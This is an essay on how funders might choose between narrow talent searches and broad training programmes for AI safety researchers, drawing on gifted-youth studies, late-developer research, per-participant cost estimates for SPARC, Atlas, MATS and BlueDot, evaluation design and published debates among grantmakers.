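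Competitors' careers also depended on where they came from. Those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than people from rich countries who had the same score, and were about half as likely to get a PhD from a top department. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish why. Poorer universities and a greater need for a well-paid job are plausible reasons, and money or a place at a university abroad could help with both. If so, a talent search might achieve more by helping a medallist from a poor country than an equally good one from the United States, whom several universities and companies already want.

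### Gifted children over five decades

The psychologist Julian Stanley began a similar study of much younger children, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The plan was to follow participants for 50 years. Its five cohorts contain more than 6,000 people, according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001). Most of them had done very well on ordinary school tests at about 12 or 13, and then took the SAT, an American university admissions exam for students several years older. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that a test for older students is hard enough that very able children get different scores.

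Kell and Wai set out what later became of three of the cohorts, along with rough figures for the American population.

| Score in early adolescence | Doctorate | At least one research paper | US science foundation grant | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 24% | 21% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Top 0.5% | 31% | 32% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Top 0.01% | 44% | 24% | 6% | 15% |
| General population | About 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% | About 1% |

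Children in the top 0.01% of ability were nearly twice as likely to earn a doctorate as those in the top 1%, and almost three times as likely to hold a patent. This contradicts the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference beyond a certain level. The top group had a lower publication rate than the middle group, but this may be partly because researchers recruited them several years later, so they were younger and had had less time to publish.

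Most of these children still didn't become leading researchers. Forty years later, 4.1% of the first two cohorts had tenure at a major research university, according to a summary that *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015) quotes. Predicting that each child would become a senior academic would have been wrong about 24 times in 25. Many of the others did well in different careers, including as executives and lawyers, but a donor who wanted researchers would have had to persuade them to choose research.

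### Why most top adults were not early stars

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. They found that top young performers and top adult performers are nearly 90% different people.

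The review's best data come from sport, where it combined studies that followed junior athletes forwards with studies that traced adult athletes backwards. Of the juniors who had competed internationally, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of the international-level adults hadn't reached that level as juniors. In chess, turnover was nearly 90% between the world's ten best players under 14 and the ten best adults.

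The 90% figure makes the overlap look smaller than many readers would expect. Güllich and colleagues combine the two groups and calculate the percentage of people who belong to only one of them. If two groups of 100 people share 50 members, there are 150 people in total and 100 of them belong to only one group, so the groups are 67% "different" even though they share half their members. The percentage is higher when the groups differ in size. The review reports that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people, but the figure would have been 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner.

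Early success still strongly predicts adult success in the same data. The odds of competing internationally as an adult were 49 times as high for athletes who had done so as juniors as for other athletes. A hypothetical population of 100,000 young athletes, with success rates close to the real ones, shows how both findings can be true.

| Group | Young athletes | Later compete internationally as adults | Success rate |
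|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 900 | 162 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 99,100 | 417 | 0.42% |

Junior internationals are more than 40 times as likely as other athletes to become adult internationals. But the other athletes outnumber them 110 to 1, so 417 of the 579 adult internationals (72%) came from that larger group.

If AI safety works in a similar way, a camp for olympiad medallists could choose very well and still miss most of the people who will shape the field. That wouldn't be a reason to ignore medallists. Finding the other 417 athletes at 15 would mean supporting about 240 people for each success, which would only make sense if the support were cheap or came after more of them had shown promise. Nobody knows the real numbers for AI safety, because it has no junior championship and most people discover it as adults.

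Güllich and colleagues also make the more controversial claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had done worse when they were young. For example, chess players ranked in the world's top three as adults had been rated 62 points below those ranked fourth to tenth at age 14, but 48 points above them at their peak. This comparison involves only 24 players. Future Nobel laureates similarly had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won.

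Critics think this reversal may come from how the samples were chosen. Michel Nivard, quoted in the blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), calls it "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage. Suppose scientists get Nobel nominations partly for their early reputation and partly for later discoveries. Someone without an early reputation needs a bigger discovery to be nominated, so the late starters among the nominees will win more often, even if early success helps everyone. The same effect could make good programmers look no better than bad ones among MATS fellows.

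Güllich and colleagues had already argued in their review that range restriction can't explain a negative relationship between early and adult performance. They are right in the simplest case, where researchers choose a sample purely by adult performance, because that would weaken a positive relationship without reversing it. But the relationship can reverse if early success also helped people get into the sample, as it plausibly did for Nobel nominees. The dispute doesn't affect the finding that most top adults weren't early stars, because that finding comes from counting people.

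It does matter for the advice of Güllich and colleagues, who tell selectors to look for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have seriously practised several subjects. By the review's own figures, passing over the top young performers would be a mistake. Even if all 417 late developers in the example had been among the best tenth of young athletes, fewer than 5% of that tenth would have succeeded, compared with 18% of the junior internationals. Breadth may well help people find work that suits them, though. Steinhardt tried economics, biology and robotics before he chose machine learning, and Olah worked on 3D printing.

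## What a funder can infer about cost and effect

Even a programme with a perfect eye for talent would be a poor use of money if its students would have done just as well without it. A funder needs to know how much a programme raises each participant's chance of becoming influential, and what that costs. Let *p*₁ be the chance with the programme, *p*₀ the same person's chance without it, and *c* the cost per participant. The number of influential researchers the programme adds per dollar is then:

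(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *c*

Suppose an open course costs $1,000 a student and raises each student's chance of becoming an influential researcher from 0.1% to 0.2%. It adds one influential researcher for every $1 million spent. A camp that costs $20,000 a student would have to raise the chance by two percentage points to do as well. A narrow programme that costs 20 times as much per student is the better buy only if it has more than 20 times the effect.

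### Costs and break-even effects

SPARC puts its costs at $100,000–150,000 a year for about 30 students, or $3,300–5,000 each. The camp's past grants suggest a higher figure. In 2022 it received $700,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures, or about $11,700 a student if the money paid only for two camps of 30. The earlier $560,000 renewal from Open Philanthropy comes to about $9,300 a student on the same assumption. The grants may have paid for staff or projects outside the camp, or the camp may have become cheaper.

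Neither figure includes volunteers' time. If a dozen instructors each gave two weeks, and their time was worth $5,000 a week, that would add $4,000 per student.

Atlas's income is public, but its spending is not. A later $2 million grant from Open Philanthropy brought the total from Atlas's two main funders to $13.8 million, $5 million of it from the Future Fund. If Atlas spent all of this on the 111 fellows of 2022 and a full class of 100 in 2023, each fellow cost about $65,000. The figure falls to about $42,000 if Atlas never spent the Future Fund's share, and rises to $90,000 if it spent its first $10 million on the 2022 fellows alone.

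Much of Atlas's cost was prize money. Its first scholarships were worth up to $50,000, and it cut them to $10,000 for its second year. A funder could probably repeat the search for far less, so Atlas's cost is weak evidence of how much talent searches have to cost.

MATS is nearly as expensive as Atlas. Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That is the right figure for deciding whether to expand the programme, though the average cost may differ. Kidd's figure leaves out the time of the mentors, who are volunteers.

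BlueDot Impact spent £440 per student in 2022, or roughly $600 at the exchange rate early that year. Its full cost per student is probably higher now. If its 2024 grant of $5 million covered that year's 3,500 students, the cost was about $1,400 each.

The table compares each pair of programmes. The third column uses $5,000 for SPARC, $65,000 for Atlas, $40,800 for MATS and $600 for BlueDot. The last column uses the other estimates above and excludes volunteers' time.

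| Costlier programme | Cheaper programme | Effect per participant must be larger by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | BlueDot | 8 | 2.4–20 |
| MATS | BlueDot | 68 | 29–68 |
| Atlas | BlueDot | 109 | 30–150 |
| MATS | SPARC | 8 | 3.5–12 |
| Atlas | SPARC | 13 | 3.6–27 |
| Atlas | MATS | 1.6 | 1–2.2 |

Of the three selective programmes, SPARC's cost per student is by far the easiest to justify. Its students cost a few times as much as BlueDot's, and it's quite plausible that ten days with a dozen impressive adults does more for a gifted teenager than 25 hours of reading and discussion does for a typical adult, though the evidence doesn't establish this.

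To match BlueDot's course per dollar, MATS and Atlas need a much bigger effect on each participant. If the course raises a student's chance of becoming influential by 0.1 percentage points, or one extra influential researcher per 1,000 students, MATS would have to raise a fellow's chance by 6.8 points and Atlas by 10.9 points. Perhaps 3–10% of MATS's early alumni have become influential. At 3%, MATS would fall short even if it were responsible for all of them, and at 10% it would have to be responsible for about two thirds.

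If BlueDot's effect is one in 10,000 instead, MATS needs an effect of only 0.68 percentage points to match it, and is probably much more cost-effective. The comparison therefore depends on whether an online course makes one extra student in 1,000 influential or one in 10,000, and nobody can tell which is right. BlueDot's 2022 course seems to have brought 20 people into the field. If each has a one in 50 chance of becoming influential, the effect is about 0.1 points, but the one in 50 is a guess. BlueDot's later students may also be less committed than those of 2022.

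The formula also leaves out speed. Kidd says MATS tries more to accelerate people already heading for AI safety than to convert others, because researchers take a long time to train and many drop out along the way. If MATS brings a fellow's career forward by one year, it buys a year of research for $40,800, which is probably less than the researcher's salary. That could be excellent value even if the fellow's chance of becoming influential hardly changed.

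Grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026, and said a shortage of people to vet projects was holding up much of the money available to the field. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $600,000 a week. If assessing SPARC's $150,000 budget takes a week, about $600,000 of other grants are delayed. This gives large funders, but not smaller donors, a reason to prefer programmes that can use millions of dollars, such as MATS or BlueDot, even if a small camp achieves more per dollar.

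### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Leaf's comparison of accepted and narrowly rejected teenagers is the only one published for any of these programmes, and it covers only three months. Nobody has published a similar study of people who go on to do AI safety research.

Years after a selection round, a fellowship could make the same comparison between applicants just above and just below its cut-off. MATS looks like a good candidate because, by its own analysis, it made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

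But influence is too rare for this to work with one cohort. The number of people needed in each group is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

If admission raised the chance of becoming influential from 2% to 4%, a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. That calculation uses 1.96 for the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power).

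We would expect about five of 120 fellows and one of 63 people on the waiting list to become influential researchers, but the counts could easily be three and two by luck. A study of this size has roughly a 12% chance of detecting the effect, so a funder could learn almost nothing from a finding of no difference. To detect the effect reliably, MATS would have to combine about 13 such cohorts, which would take more than four years at three cohorts a year, and then wait several more years for the last fellows to become influential.

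An experiment would be even harder to run at the other programmes. SPARC takes 30 students a year, so it would need about 38 years to reach 1,100. If BlueDot doubled its students' chances of becoming influential from 0.1% to 0.2%, a study would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the change, and BlueDot has trained only 12,000. Even if ethics and cost were not obstacles, no experiment of a practical size could directly measure a broad course's effect on influence.

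A waiting list is also an imperfect comparison group. Some people on it may get a place when others withdraw, and others will join a different fellowship or apply to MATS again. MATS found that returning applicants do better in admissions than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get past the early stages. Each person who gets similar training elsewhere makes MATS's effect look smaller. Mentors may also have admitted the stronger applicants, which would make the effect look larger. Each group of mentors ranks its own applicants, so MATS has no single admissions cutoff where people on either side could be compared.

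MATS could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good. Kidd has asked what such an experiment would achieve if its results took 6–18 months, though he has also tried to make the best case for it. He would welcome an independent evaluator of AI safety programmes, but thinks the job needs people who understand AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers already struggle to hire.

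Even a good study of this kind would measure only the programme's effect on borderline applicants, but a talent search justifies its costs by what its best few people do, and they are well above the admission cutoff. The effect on them could be much larger, if a future founder gets more out of a good mentor than an average fellow does, or close to zero, because the most impressive applicants are the most likely to succeed anyway. The borderline estimate is the right one for a funder deciding whether MATS should grow from 100 fellows to 120, but it is a poor guide to whether MATS should exist.

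### Earlier outcomes that could stand in for influence

A funder could study an outcome more common than influence, such as whether people work full-time on AI safety. Suppose 80% of fellows do so two years later, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list. Comparing the 120 people offered places in a single MATS round with the 63 on its waiting list would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 290 people in each group, which would mean combining several rounds.

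A programme's success rate would depend on what counts as working on AI safety. In its follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 61% of fellows were in full-time AI safety work, a figure that seems to include independent researchers and PhD students. Only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, so the rate would fall to 6% if the funder counted only fellows hired by an established organisation. That definition would wrongly exclude a PhD student with a good supervisor, but the broader one gives too much credit for someone who is living on savings between applications.

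Funders can also distort an outcome by rewarding it. Imagine that a fellowship has one place left and two applicants.

| Applicant | Chance of a safety job without the fellowship | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already well connected | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Able but unknown | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

If the funder judges the fellowship by its placement rate, its staff have an incentive to pick the first applicant, although the second would gain six times as much. A selective programme can raise its placement rate this way year after year while its effect shrinks. An open course can do this less because it admits most applicants.

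Measuring job placements can also miss the benefits that matter most. Marius Hobbhahn was already committed to AI safety when he joined MATS, so a study of employment might record no effect on him, even though he credits the programme with the existence of Apollo Research.

To estimate a programme's effect on influence, a funder has to multiply its effect on employment by the chance that an added worker becomes influential. If MATS raised employment by 20 points and 5% of the added workers became influential, it would raise the chance of influence by one point, well short of the 6.8 points it would need to be as cost-effective as a course with an effect of one in 1,000. But the 5% is an assumption, and Hobbhahn's case shows that this method can miss a fellowship's biggest successes. Both errors could also differ between programmes. A teenager who enters the field because of a camp may have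 better or worse prospects than an adult who enters because of a course.

Kidd's more basic objection is that most of the benefit of AI safety work is supposed to be a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term. He thinks the available substitute measures might be highly misleading. Influence can mislead too, since a researcher can change what many others do without making the world safer.

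Funders could make more use of assessments by people who have worked with a programme's participants, which employers already rely on. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they put the most weight on having worked with someone or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. They wanted mentors to grade every fellow on the same qualities, including research taste and independence. If several programmes used the same form, and outside researchers graded some of the work without knowing who had produced it, a funder could at least compare participants' skills on one scale. The funder would still need grades for participants before the programme, or for people who didn't attend, to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection.

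### What funders and critics recommend

Much of the published debate is about whether capacity building is worthwhile at all, and people who agree on that can still want very different programmes.

Asya Bergal is the most prominent advocate of capacity building. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she writes that when she joined what is now Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time evenly between technical grants and capacity building. She moved to capacity building full-time because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grants have improved since, but that the field still badly underrates capacity building. She also thinks many of the people about to be hired by organisations such as METR or Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding or joining an organisation that brings in others. Her team has 11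 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers.

Her list of projects she would like to fund covers both narrow searches and broad training. It includes retreats for promising university students, introductory workshops for policymakers and other elite audiences, large events for newcomers, and videos for people who have never thought about AI risk. She thinks programmes and events can do a lot of good without being exceptionally well run, whereas most books and videos reach few people. If she is right, it makes sense to fund many organisers, though each could still run a selective programme.

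Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research support Bergal's general case. Greenblatt agrees that people do too little capacity building, and adds that researchers should spend more of their own time on it. Shlegeris thinks it has left the world in a much better position, especially the work that gets people to think through the issues around very powerful AI, but he is less sure how many of the people Bergal has in mind could found or lead a capacity-building organisation. Neither argues for broad programmes. If anything, Greenblatt's advice favours small ones, since a researcher can mentor only a few people at a time, though the same researcher could also give a talk to hundreds.

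Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in the comments on Bergal's post that capacity building has no typical value, since some of it is predictably extremely good for the world and some predictably extremely bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. He distrusts programmes that move people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and prefers those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening.

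A programme could pass or fail that test whether it is a camp for 30 teenagers or a course for 10,000. But if a programme does harm, a low cost per participant makes its cost-effectiveness worse. A cheap course that slightly harmed each student could do far more damage per dollar than an expensive camp.

Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential sympathisers or giving power to people who make the field worse. She counts Sam Bankman-Fried, the fraudster who founded FTX, among the serious negatives in the record of groups concerned with global catastrophes. She judges that the benefits have been much larger, but says this is a personal estimate and leaves most of the counterarguments aside.

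Habryka made his objection to breadth in a debate under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post in which Kidd argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who build organisations. Kidd wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. At its present growth rate of 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time, and tenfold growth would take 33% a year. Kidd makes the standard case for a broad pipeline. He thinks founders and training programmes are the main constraint, and he isn't worried that rapid growth would lower the field's quality, because funders and later programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high.

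Habryka replied that the filter would stop working, because people whom the field has attracted and then rejected feel they deserve its money and jobs, and so have a reason to work against its judgement. They learn what selectors want to hear, which makes applications and references less informative. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their standards and inflate grades. He also thought that the median MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half of the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival.

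Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Habryka answered that he would expect the rate to fall if more people were trying to get past the selectors. The rate doesn't show who is right, because a programme could reject 96% of a poor pool and still choose badly. Mentors' average ratings hardly changed over four cohorts, which doesn't fit well with either a collapse in quality or a steady rise.

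Part of the disagreement is about what makes a good fellow. Kidd thinks MATS has moved from theoretical work towards experiments, so its fellows spend more time on machine learning and less on strategy, which he considers an improvement. He also thinks the share of fellows who could open up new lines of research has probably fallen while their number has generally risen, so the two men could both be right about what happened. Another commenter thought MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in alignment, and anyone who believes that would see little value in the higher number.

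Others think the field has the wrong mix of people. Topaz (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, points out that technical and policy programmes train thousands of people a year, while organisations lack programme managers, operations staff and leaders. Able young people take research fellowships even when the work doesn't suit them, because there is no comparable route into other jobs. This argument concerns what programmes should teach and whom they should recruit, and a funder could act on it with either a small residency or a large course.

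The case for cheap training may be strongest for experienced generalists. *AI safety is maturing* reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most jobs at that level, whereas the judgement and contacts those jobs require take years to acquire. Employers have already tested these people over long careers, so a funder could skip much of the search and pay only for an introduction to the field.

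This preference for seniority already appeared in 2023, when Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. Respondents most wanted more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. Many also asked for policymakers and senior researchers. Their answers favour recruiting from specific professions over both teenage camps and general courses, but the sample was small and made up of people the organisers knew.

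### AI progress and the value of training beginners

All these estimates assume that the people a programme trains will still be useful when they are ready. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who started seriously studying AI safety in the following year would never become as good at research as frontier AI systems. The commenter expected very powerful AI in 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of training.

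The employers MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice badly designed generated code that juniors tend to accept. Automation therefore seems to be raising the standard a newcomer has to meet. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research within a year or two.

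Programs that take longer to produce researchers lose more of their value when less time remains for useful safety research. Suppose ten years remain, and a MATS fellow becomes productive after six months, an open-course student after 18 months and a 17-year-old camp student after six years. They then have 9.5, 8.5 and 4 useful years. If only three years remain, they have 2.5, 1.5 and none. The course student's value relative to the fellow's falls from about 90% to 60%, and the camp student's from about 40% to zero.

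The main reply is that many newcomers contribute within a year of first hearing about the field. If the course student becomes productive after nine months, she has 2.25 productive years out of three, and her relative value is still 90%. Bergal therefore thinks most capacity building looks good even if powerful AI arrives very soon. However, funders are more likely to remember people who contributed quickly, and nobody has published the typical delay for everyone who starts a course.

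Another commenter added that newcomers can use AI models to learn faster and fill gaps in their skills, so they may not need years of research experience. The first commenter conceded that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but expected that people without some minimum knowledge of AI safety would soon add nothing to the work of the AI agents they managed.

Short timelines thus count most clearly against searches for teenagers, and less against quick courses for adults. They might strengthen the case for seeking out people who create new lines of research. Most of the technical organisations in MATS's interviews expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A funder might then want to spend heavily on a few of them. But selectors are poor at recognising them from an application, and some of the employers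 complained that even a three-month project doesn't show who can work independently and who only does well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many candidates.

Money is also becoming less scarce. One commenter expected large donations from people at Anthropic to reach the field soon, leaving the field short of people and projects to fund. New programmes take time to set up and tend to start small and grow, as MATS did, so a donor who waits for that money to arrive may find nobody ready to fund.

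### How each strategy depends on the other

A talent search's results depend on who has heard of the field. MATS found its first five fellows through an open course. Holton describes MATS as the next step for many AI Safety Camp participants and concludes that funders can't cleanly compare the two programmes' costs per researcher. Each programme is worth more when the other exists.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a course teaches 2,000 people at $600 each, a fellowship trains 100 people at $40,800 each, and they add the following numbers of influential researchers.

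| What the funder pays for | Cost | Influential researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Course only | $1.2 million | 1 |
| Fellowship only | $4.1 million | 6 |
| Both | $5.3 million | 10 |

If neither programme exists, the fellowship is the better buy, at about $680,000 per influential researcher compared with $1.2 million for the course. But if the fellowship already exists, adding the course produces four more researchers for $1.2 million, or $300,000 each. If the course already exists, adding the fellowship produces nine more at about $450,000 each. The course is therefore the better buy when the funder judges each programme as an addition to the other. The course could truthfully claim four researchers and the fellowship nine, although together they produce only ten.

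A broad pipeline helps a talent search more when selectors can judge applicants accurately. If MATS's assessments of applicants correlated 0.5 with their later performance, doubling the number of applicants without changing their quality would raise the average fellow's performance from 1.01 to 1.15 standard deviations above the average applicant's. If the correlation were only 0.2, the increase would be from 0.41 to 0.46, and most of the money spent on finding extra applicants would be wasted.

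Habryka's worry about rejected applicants fits into the same calculation. If the larger pool contained more people who had learned to impress selectors, and this lowered the correlation from 0.5 to 0.44, the gain from doubling the pool would disappear. A funder who expands the early stages may therefore also need to pay for better ways to judge people, such as work trials or a year of shared meetings in a student group.

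The supply of mentors sets another limit. When mentors are scarce, a course that produces another 100 good applicants mostly makes the fellowship more competitive. If a talent search or a recruitment drive among senior researchers produced one more good mentor, several of those applicants could get places. The better strategy for a funder therefore depends on which stage is short of people, and it can change as soon as someone funds that stage.

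Coefficient Giving now runs its own narrow search. According to its appeal for grantmakers, its staff identify a gap in the field, headhunt a founder for a new project and help set it up. They shifted towards this as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, and because open calls hadn't brought good applications for many of the gaps. The search takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications does.

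The appeal also named four people whom Coefficient Giving had hired early in their careers and who soon moved large sums. A commenter pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. An open student group and two fellowships had already done much to prepare one of them, Catherine Brewer, before the funder's search found her.
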